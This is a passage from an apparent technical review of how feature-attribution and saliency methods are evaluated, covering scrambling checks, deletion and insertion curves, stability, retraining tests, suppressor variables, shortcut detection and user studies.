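They also object that scrambling the last layers leaves much of the network unchanged. In the alarm network, for example, the output layer multiplies the first ReLU by 1 and the second by −1. If we replace these weights with random numbers a and b, the gradient at (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0, 0, a, 0), because the second ReLU is off. Unless a is zero, x3 is still the only relevant feature, so the ranking by absolute score stays the same. The gradient therefore seems to fail the test, although it is exactly right for both networks. In ResNet-34, where shortcut connections carry signals past each layer, Binder and colleagues found that the logits before and after scrambling a layer were clearly correlated. A correct explanation should therefore stay similar too.

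The ranking also conflicted with tests that change the image instead of the network. When Binder and colleagues covered regions with blurred patches, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient methods that had outperformed them in the scrambling test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results also depend on the task. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label.

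Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two fixes in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first averages each heatmap over 50 noisy copies of the image before the heatmaps are compared, and scrambles the layers from the input upwards. This reduced the advantage of noisy methods. On the VGG-16 network, the largest gap between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on the SSIM scale, so noise explains only a small part of that gap.

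The second repair drops the similarity measure. It scrambles the whole network and calculates

(entropy after − entropy before) / (entropy before),

where entropy measures how evenly the scores spread over the bins of a histogram. The idea is that a random network should give a more disordered map. No method was best on all the networks and datasets tested. The assumption may not always hold, either. When the team behind *GeoXplain* (2026) scrambled a weather-forecasting network, the maps from Integrated Gradients and RISE became nearly constant. A flat map can have low entropy, depending on how the user sets the bins.

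The choice of similarity measure still matters in recent work. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambled the last three layers of VGG-16 to test SplitLRP, a propagation method. The rank correlation between the new and original maps was about 1.00, which suggests a clear failure, but SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56. Since the test changed only the last layers, even a correlation of 1.00 doesn't prove that the method ignores the weights. *GeoXplain* uses the test more modestly, to catch programming errors, and treats passing it as necessary for a valid explanation but not as proof of one.

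### Deletion and insertion curves

Several comparisons in earlier sections used deletion and insertion. Deletion removes features in order of their scores, highest first, and insertion adds them to an empty input in the same order. The network's outputs after each step form a curve, usually summarized by the area under it, which is roughly the average output. A good order gives a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

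For the alarm at (1, 1, 1, 1), with zeros for absent features, Integrated Gradients gives x1, x2 and x4 each a score of zero. Software has to break this tie, and the table shows an unfavorable order.

| Scores | Order | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | x3, x1, x2, x4 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | x3, x4, x1, x2 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 |

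Deletion can't distinguish the two, because removing the dial x3 silences the alarm, and after that the order of the other features makes no difference. Insertion does distinguish them, with average outputs of 0.6 and 0.4, because the alarm also needs a detector. If software breaks the tie at random, it puts the thermometer second only one time in three, so Integrated Gradients would often match the Shapley values.

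The replacement values can reverse a result. Suppose that absent features take the values (0, 0, 1, 0), which leave the dial on. Deleting in the Shapley order now gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. An order that starts with the two detectors gives 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, which is better. The scores haven't changed, but they were computed for a different baseline.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on image classifiers. They scored more than 2,000 photographs with over 15 methods and repeated the deletion test with 11 kinds of replacement, including zeros, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement, so a researcher could choose one that makes a favoured method rank first.

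Even for linear models, the best scoring method depends on how the test changes features. Picard and colleagues prove that when the test deletes features by setting them to zero, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion give the best possible deletion order. When the test instead adds random noise to features, plain gradients and SmoothGrad give the best order. For example, let f = x1 + 3x2 at (6, 1). Setting x1 to 0 lowers f by 6 and setting x2 to 0 lowers it by 3, so x1 seems more important. Adding 0.5 to x1 raises f by 0.5 and adding 0.5 to x2 raises it by 1.5, so by this test x2 seems more important.

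Insertion rankings were more stable, but Picard and colleagues don't consider them more reliable. About 80 percent of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, because insertion starts from an image with no real content. A method can score well by quickly choosing pixels that make the network process the picture as it would a normal one. Most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data. The "empty" images weren't neutral, since the network assigned classes to most of them with high confidence.

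Their own replacement is an image optimised to bring the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. It removed more information than the usual replacements while staying closer to the training data. The optimisation partly guarantees the first result, because they measured the remaining information by the size of the logits, which the network computes from that same layer. Each network also needs its own image, so the test is no longer exactly the same for different networks.

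When tests compare scoring methods on language models, the number of words removed can distort the results. Some tests keep each word with a probability equal to its score, so a method with generally higher scores keeps more words. In a ten-word sentence, a method with an average score of 0.2 keeps about two words, while one with an average of 0.6 keeps about six. Huang and Chan (2026) correct for this in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They raise all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words, and they repeat the test for different shares. With this correction, no method was consistently best at finding words that are enough to preserve the output.

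### Testing the size of the scores

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the features, so doubling the highest score doesn't change their results. Fidelity and infidelity also use the sizes of the scores. Both remove many random groups of features and compare the sum of each group's scores with the resulting drop in output. Fidelity, in one common definition, is the correlation between these sums and drops, and infidelity is the average squared difference between them.

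The result depends on group size. The table gives the values for every group of one or two features in the alarm, with zeros as replacements.

| Group size | Measure | Shapley values | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fidelity (higher is better) | 0.96 | 1 |
| 1 | Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.04 | 0 |
| 2 | Fidelity | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 2 | Infidelity | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Integrated Gradients perfectly predicts the effect of removing a single feature. It does worse on pairs because it gives the two detectors a total of 0, while removing both lowers the output by 1. With groups of three, every removal silences the alarm, so the output always drops by the same amount and fidelity is undefined. Kiourti and colleagues removed half the pixels of a digit image at a time, which tests something very different from removing one small patch. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*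 reports that measures like fidelity disagree with one another on tabular data, as the scoring methods do.

### Scores trained on their own test

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, optimise the area under the curves directly. Their method, Ra-NEM, is a learned explainer like the one described earlier, but with a different training procedure:

1. The explainer scores the pixels of a training image.
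2. The software adds random noise to the scores, keeps the k highest-scoring pixels and replaces the rest. It chooses k at random each time.
3. Training adjusts the scores to raise the probability of the class that the classifier predicted for the full image.

Choosing k at random covers every point on the curve on average, without running the classifier at all of them. Møller and colleagues compared Ra-NEM with eight other methods on four image classifiers. They subtracted the deletion area from the insertion area, so higher scores are better. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. It took 0.004 seconds to make a heatmap, while RISE took 12.8 seconds. Ra-NEM was best on three of the classifiers but fifth on VGG-16, where RISE scored 0.139 higher. Training a method to do well on this test therefore doesn't guarantee that it will score best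 on new images.

A high score on a test that a method was trained for shows that the training worked and that better orders exist than those of earlier methods. But it isn't independent evidence that the relevance scores match the network in any other sense. The earlier alarm example showed this, since an order that ranks the thermometer above the second detector can be perfect on both curves.

Møller and colleagues also report that, on one classifier, ResNet50, the prediction changed after they removed 17 percent of the image in Ra-NEM's order, compared with 24 percent in RISE's. But this test also removes pixels by setting them to zero, as Ra-NEM's training sometimes does. The ranking of three methods stayed the same whether noise, zeros or blur replaced the pixels, but those are the three replacements used to train Ra-NEM. A stronger test would use a replacement not used in training. Ra-NEM's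 heatmaps did change when Møller and colleagues scrambled the classifier, and they were the most stable under small changes to the image, neither of which follows directly from the training goal.

There may be no single ranking that gives the best set of features at every size. Suppose the alarm also has a weak panic button x5, so that the output is the larger of f and 0.6x5, and every input is 1. The best single feature to insert is x5, which gives 0.6. The best pair is x3 and a detector, which gives 1 and doesn't include x5. Inserting x5 first gives a slightly higher average output (0.70 compared with 0.67), so optimising the area would choose an order whose first two features are not the best pair.

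### Small changes and deliberate manipulation

Stability tests compare an instance's scores with those of similar inputs. A typical measure, sensitivity, is the largest difference between the instance's scores and those of nearby inputs with the same predicted class. It makes sense to run both this test and the scrambling test, because the random-number program passes the scrambling test but fails this one, and a program that always returns the same heatmap does the opposite.

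Stability matters most when someone has a motive to change the scores. The owner of a network can do this with almost no effect on its predictions. Let

h = f + 0.001 × sin(1000 × (x4 − 1)).

This never differs from the alarm's output by more than 0.001, and the two are equal at (1, 1, 1, 1). But the added term has slope 1 at x4 = 1, so the gradient changes from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 1), and the thermometer looks as important as the dial. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients hardly change, because they depend on larger changes in x4. However, an owner can also manipulate methods that replace features, as the altered alarm g and the attack on SHAP showed earlier. An auditor who suspects manipulation should therefore compare methods that use different kinds of altered input.

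Even without an attacker, scores can be unstable because the network itself is unstable. Kiourti and colleagues added noise to copies of an image. When the noise changed each value by at most 0.05, the network misclassified about half the copies. When the limit was 0.06, it misclassified 85 percent. The copies still looked like the original, but the scores for misclassified copies explained different predictions, so there was no reason to expect them to match the original's scores.

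Kiourti and colleagues therefore count an input as similar only if it is close to the original and its logit for the predicted class differs by at most δ. They train a small generative network for each image to produce such inputs, then average the change in the scores. Training takes from 46 seconds to about 3 minutes per image.

They tested this on well-trained and badly trained versions of three classifiers. The older sensitivity measure ranked the scoring methods differently for the two versions. On small colour photographs, for instance, Integrated Gradients was the least stable method for the well-trained network but fourth for the badly trained one. The new measure gave the same ranking for both. SmoothGrad was among the most stable methods but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients was less stable and had higher fidelity. A method chosen for stability alone could therefore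 describe the network poorly.

The new definition is an improvement, but Kiourti and colleagues apply it loosely in their tests. They set δ to 5, and with two classes a drop of 5 in one logit can lower a probability from 0.99 to 0.5. The training formula, as printed, also penalises generated images whose logit has fallen by *less* than δ, which pushes the outputs apart.

Similar outputs can have different explanations. For example, the alarm's gradient jumps from the detectors to the dial, and it is correct on both sides of the jump. A test that requires the explanations on both sides to match would favour a method that hides a real change in what limits the output.

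### Retraining after removal

All tests that remove features share a problem. If the output changes, the network may have lost information that it needs, or it may be reacting to an input unlike anything in its training data. Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to rule out the second explanation:

1. Score the features of every training and test example.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring features in each example with an uninformative value.
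3. Train a new network on the altered data and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with larger shares.

The new network was trained on altered inputs, so they are no longer unfamiliar to it at test time. The further its accuracy falls, the more important the removed features seem to have been. This test requires a lot of training. Comparing six methods at five shares of removed features, with three training runs each to reduce the effect of chance, takes 90 new networks. Krishna and colleagues add that many users can't retrain the underlying model because they have no access to it.

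ROAR also tests a different network from the one that produced the scores. Suppose that x3 and x4 are always equal in the alarm's data. The original network uses x3 but not x4, and a correct score reflects this. But after ROAR removes x3, the new network learns to use x4 and is just as accurate, so the correct score appears uninformative. The reverse test, KAR ("keep and retrain"), keeps only the highest-scoring features. A method that wrongly ranked x4 first and a detector second would get a perfect result, because those two features are enough to train an accurate network.

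The pattern of removed features can also reveal the class. Suppose a method gives its highest score to x3 whenever the alarm sounds and to x4 whenever it doesn't, and ROAR replaces the top feature with 0.5. The new network can then predict the class from the position of the 0.5, so its accuracy stays high even if the removed values were essential. In images, the shape of a removed area can also reveal an object. A later variant called ROAD ("remove and debias") fills each gap with a noisy average of the neighbouring pixels, which makes the shape harder to see. It also skips the retraining, so it again relies on the original network to process the altered images.

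ROAR's result is closest to the feature-selection definition of strong relevance, which depends on the information in a dataset. It is useful for deciding which sensors to install for future networks. A fall in accuracy after retraining is only indirect evidence that a score correctly explains the present network, and if accuracy doesn't fall, that doesn't show that the score was wrong.

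## Testing whether scores support what readers conclude

A score can describe a network correctly and still lead readers to a false conclusion. The tests in the previous section can't detect this because they check scores against the network, not against what readers infer from them, so each common inference needs separate evidence.

### Features that help without carrying information

Many readers take a high score to mean that a feature carries information about the class. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a counterexample in which a doctor measures blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has ignored instructions and eaten breakfast. In their simulation,

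glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise,

where diabetes is 1 or 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen percent of patients have diabetes, whatever they eat. Suppose the reading is 130. After a breakfast with 20 grams of carbohydrates, the probability of diabetes is above 99 percent. After 100 grams it is below 0.1 percent, because the breakfast accounts for the high reading.

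A good classifier therefore needs breakfast size as an input, and a large breakfast gets a negative Shapley value. A reader who takes this score as information about diabetes might conclude that a large breakfast protects against it. Breakfast size is a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the class but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Lighting can play the same role in photographs.

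Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce the problem to two features. The class y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and

x1 = y + noise 1, x2 = noise 2.

The two noises are normally distributed, with standard deviations s1 and s2 and a correlation of c. By itself, x2 predicts the class no better than chance. But the most accurate classifier possible uses the sign of f = w1x1 + w2x2, with

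w1 = α, w2 = −α × c × s1/s2,

where α makes the squared weights sum to 1. If s1² = 0.8, s2² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71, so the feature with no information about the class gets slightly more weight than the one with all of it. Using x2 raises the accuracy from 87 to 97 percent.

Wilming and Kieslich's team then derived the score each method gives x2 when c is not zero. The gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients, standard LRP and SHAP (with both marginal and conditional value functions) generally give x2 a nonzero score. The nearest counterfactual example also changes x2. Deletion tests don't expose the problem because removing x2 makes the classifier worse, which counts in favour of a method that scored x2 highly.

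A few methods give x2 exactly zero, and they do it by using the correlations in the training data. One of them, called Pattern, scores a feature by its covariance with the output. For x2 this is

α × c × s1 × s2 − α × c × (s1/s2) × s2² = 0.

The result also holds with more than two features. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) generated images in which they knew which pixels were related to the class and which were suppressors. Most of the methods they tested could not distinguish the two kinds of pixel.

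### What counts as a correct explanation

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) blame the order in which researchers work. Researchers usually design an algorithm first and then look for uses, without stating what a correct answer would be. Haufe and colleagues want them to ask what users need to know and turn that into a formal definition before they design a method, analyse it mathematically and test it on data for which they know the right answer.

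One proposed requirement, the statistical association property, is that a feature may get a nonzero score only if it is associated with the class by itself. Its proponents consider this necessary for finding faults in models, for scientific discovery and for choosing what to change in the real world.

The property is too strict as a general rule. In the example of John and colleagues, the label is 1 when two binary features differ. If the features are independent and each value is equally likely, neither feature by itself is associated with the label, so a method with the property would have to give both a score of zero.

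Martin and Haufe accept that looking at features one at a time is not enough, so they change the value function of the Shapley formula. They treat the other features as if someone had set them by hand, rather than observed them. If someone sets the glucose value to 130, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so knowing about breakfast reveals nothing about diabetes and breakfast scores zero. Features that matter only in combination can still get credit. But the user has to know which variables cause which, and few users of a large dataset do.

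Another, more basic reply is that if a network uses a suppressor, the explanation should report it. Chen and colleagues argue that most explanations should be true to the model, since the model is what people want explained. If a clerk records a breakfast of 100 grams as 20 grams, the diagnosis changes from healthy to diabetic, so anyone responsible for the network needs to know that this entry matters.

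Haufe and colleagues question whether such a model "uses" the feature at all. If the patient really eats more, the glucose reading rises too, and the best classifier subtracts exactly that increase, so its output stays the same. Both sides are right, but Chen and colleagues' argument applies to a change in the record, and Haufe and colleagues' to a change in the patient. A score of zero for breakfast suits a scientist looking for causes of diabetes, but it would mislead an engineer deciding which inputs to check for errors.

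The distinction matters in practice when the feature is sex or race. Sex may get a high score in a hiring model because the model relies on a prejudice in its training data, or because it uses sex to remove its influence on another feature. The score alone can't show which explanation is right, and in the second case, forcing the model to ignore sex could make its decisions less fair.

### What the network learned or what stands out

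People also read a heatmap as showing what the network has learned. In a well-known 2019 example, LRP scores for a classifier that distinguished horses from cars highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common in one class, so researchers concluded that LRP had exposed a shortcut, a feature that predicts the class only because of how the data was collected.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether such a watermark gets a high score because the network relies on it or because it stands out visually. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and trained 25 networks on each of three versions:

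- Confounded: 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had a translucent watermark.
- Balanced: half the images in each class had it.
- No watermark: none of the images had it.

The first group of networks did learn the shortcut. Clark and colleagues measured how well each network separated the classes on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The confounded networks scored 0.92 on data like their training data but only 0.79 on balanced data. The balanced networks scored about 0.89 on all three versions of the data.

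The team then gave every network the same test images with and without the watermark and computed scores with five methods. They divided the average absolute score in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 1 without the watermark and rose to about 2 with it in all three groups, even for networks that had never seen a watermark in training. Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in the ratio. Whether a network had trained on confounded or balanced data explained only 2 to 3 percent.

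An edge detector that doesn't use the network gave similar results. In another experiment, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding so that dark pixels had high numbers. The pictures were the same and the networks were about as accurate, but GradientSHAP (related to Integrated Gradients) and the basic LRP rule now gave the bright watermark less relevance than the same area without it. Integrated Gradients did the same for networks trained with watermarks. These methods multiply by the input or by its difference from a baseline, so they are especially sensitive to how brightness is encoded.

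A second study changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. Networks could use brightness as a shortcut in one version of the data but not in the others. Again, for four of the five methods, the brightness channel's score depended mainly on how bright the test image was.

A highlighted watermark is therefore very weak evidence that the network has learned a shortcut. The scores may still be right about the network. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative scores from cancelling. If one watermark pixel adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3, the watermark has no overall effect, but its average absolute score is 3. A network trained on balanced data may well process the watermark to subtract it.

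The study also covers less than its title suggests. All five methods use gradients or backward passes and were run with default settings, and all the networks were of one standard convolutional type. Methods that cover or replace parts of the image might do better. A more direct test for this shortcut is to add the watermark to pictures of cats and see whether the network then classifies them as dogs.

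### Whether changing the feature would change the output

Readers also often assume that raising a feature with a positive score would raise the output, and that changing a feature with a score of zero would have no effect. For example, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's result.

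Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this inference can fail for any method with two properties:

- Completeness (the efficiency axiom): the scores sum to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline.
- Linearity: if f is a sum of functions that each use one feature, every feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. A network with one input is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the instance be 1. Completeness then requires a score of f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for each of these functions:

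| Function | Score at x = 1 | Effect of a small increase in x |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | Raises the output |
| 2x − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) | 1 | None |
| 2x − 4 ReLU(x − 0.75) | 1 | Lowers the output |

The general theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves by at most δ. The user has two possibilities in mind, such as "rising" and "falling", and chooses between them by looking only at the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

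(success rate for "rising" networks) + (success rate for "falling" networks) ≤ 1,

where each rate is for the network on which the user does worst. Tossing a coin also gives a sum of 1, so in this sense the scores are no better than guessing.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values more than δ away from it. Second, the possible networks must include functions that behave in any chosen way near the instance and consist of simple linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition. The proof works the same way as the table. Bending the function far from the instance can give the feature any score without changing what happens nearby.

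The theorem applies only to methods that satisfy completeness, which excludes occlusion and contextual importance, so it doesn't prove that relevance scores in general are useless, as people sometimes claim. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient answers the question if the changes are small enough. And a score of 1 in the table correctly describes the total difference from the baseline. It is wrong only if read as a prediction about nearby values.

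The theorem is also about the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the direction or the size of the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests changed single pixels, which often have little effect by themselves, so changing larger regions might have given different results.

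*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves another impossibility result about very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It shows that scores for single features can't represent these functions, whereas scores for groups can. This is a reason to score the alarm's two smoke detectors together.

The simplest way to find out what effect a change has is to make the change and run the network. For one feature, a sweep of about a hundred runs is usually enough. Testing several features at once takes more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs are needed to detect, with over 90 percent reliability, whether 5 percent changes in ten features can move the output by more than 1 percent. Their estimate assumes a limit on how steeply the network's output can change.

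### Finding planted shortcuts

Developers often use relevance scores to look for shortcuts they don't already know about. Researchers can test this use by planting a shortcut in the training data and checking whether the scores reveal it.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) found that relevance scores can reveal shortcuts in networks that take both an image and a text. The team planted a shortcut, either a marker in the image or a line of text naming a site, and measured the share of relevance that went to each kind of input. On handwritten digits, the image marker raised the image's average share from 39.6 to 74.9 percent, and the text line raised the text's share from 41.2 to 72.9 percent. The method compared each input's shares with those of a reference population and flagged all the image shortcuts and 73.8 percent of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. A looser threshold caught 81.0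 percent of the text shortcuts, with false alarms on 4.4 percent of the digits and 6.7 percent of a set of chest X-rays.

This task is easier than most because it has only two possible answers, "image" and "text". The false alarm rates also come from inputs without a shortcut, so they don't show whether a marker would cause a false alarm in a network that ignores it, which is the comparison that caused trouble in the watermark study.

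*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* planted a small patch as a shortcut in a three-class set of training photographs, varied how common it was, and added the same patch to test images of ships. As the patch became more common in training, the network misclassified more of these ships as dogs, and more of the highest-scoring pixels lay inside the patch. This trend is better evidence that the scores reflect what the network relies on than a single striking map would be.

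Results are worse when the planted feature doesn't stand out. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the class depends on small shapes made of four squares, placed on backgrounds that can act as suppressors. Popular methods did not highlight the shapes consistently, and some did worse than edge detectors that ignore the network. Clark and colleagues suspect that many benchmarks are too easy because their planted features are conspicuous. An artificial lesion pasted into a brain scan, for example, may get a high score for that reason alone.

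Developers rarely have a known answer to compare the scores with. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that most searches for shortcuts inspect one image at a time, without a statistical test on the whole dataset. Its method divides every image into the same blocks, ranks the blocks by relevance and compares the average ranks between models. This can reveal a shortcut that always appears in the same place, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, but it is less suited to one whose position varies.

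### Comparing maps with annotations

Another kind of benchmark compares a heatmap with an outline drawn by an expert. The usual measure of overlap takes the pixels that score above a threshold and divides the area they share with the outlined region by the total area the two cover. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) shows how much this overlap depends on the threshold, using 500 images of skin lesions and a network that detects melanoma. The table gives the overlap for five of the seven methods at three thresholds. The last column gives the area under the curve of overlap for thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, which Aksoy recommends instead of the overlap at a single threshold.

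| Method | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI (Integrated Gradients summed over regions) | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME ranks fourth of the seven methods at a threshold of 0.3 and first at 0.7, although its overlap is the same at every threshold. Aksoy writes that the threshold can alter rankings by over 200 percentage points, but that number describes relative differences in overlap, not changes in rank. The area is a fairer summary than the overlap at any single threshold, but it still depends on weighting all thresholds equally.

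A more serious problem is that the outline marks the lesion, which may not be what the network used. This network found only 60 percent of the melanomas, so it may often have relied on something else. If it did, a correct map would get a lower score than one that always highlighted the lesion. Overlap with an expert's outline is good evidence about a scoring method only when there are other reasons to believe the network uses the outlined area.

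### Whether the scores help people

Even a correct score is useful only if people can do something with it. Researchers often test this by asking people to predict a network's output for a new case.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, ran such a test with 200 people. Each saw graphs of artificial measurements over time, with highlighted sections that supposedly determined a simulated AI's decision. Participants practised predicting the decision on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted it for 20 more without feedback. Baer and colleagues had designed the decision rule, so they knew which section mattered. They split participants into four groups of about 50, and the highlighted section overlapped with the true one by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent, depending on the group.

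People predicted less accurately with 70 or 55 percent overlap than with 100 percent. Accuracy did not drop further from 70 to 55 percent, and the comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. Small gains on a test of faithfulness may therefore make no difference to users. Even with perfectly correct highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong rule when asked what the AI was using.

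The artificial data are a strength of this study. Baer and colleagues point out that in earlier studies with photographs, people could often recognise the object themselves and succeed despite a poor heatmap. Several of those studies found no clear link between a method's faithfulness and people's performance. But participants in this study had no expert knowledge to combine with the highlighting, so a doctor reading a familiar kind of scan might benefit more or be misled more easily.

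*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) studied how people reason with scores by asking 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's decisions from five features, such as the acidity and alcohol content of a wine. When the scores had signs, all the students came to use the same strategy of adding up the bars on each side, often counting only the largest. When the scores showed only importance, without a direction, the students used three strategies. In one, they ignored the feature values and looked for patterns in the scores alone, which Bin Rawshan and colleagues consider flawed. Some students became confused and stopped using the scores.

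SHAP scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output, so adding up the bars is a good way to get the right answer, even for someone who has learned nothing about how the model classifies wine. A test that shows signed scores for the case people have to predict may therefore measure arithmetic more than understanding. A harder test would remove the scores before asking for predictions.

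The evidence on whether explanations help people find errors is also discouraging. Bin Rawshan and colleagues cite a series of large experiments in which explanations could make people worse at noticing a model's mistakes. Baer and colleagues cite some studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI whether or not it was right, and others in which explanations reduced excessive reliance. In a study of bird identification, deliberately wrong explanations lowered people's accuracy, especially that of non-experts.

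Many studies avoid these difficulties by asking people to rate the explanations. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether heatmaps gave enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. Such ratings are a poor substitute for a test of understanding. Baer and colleagues found that people's own ratings were correlated with their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, and users of a real network seldom know whether an explanation is correct.
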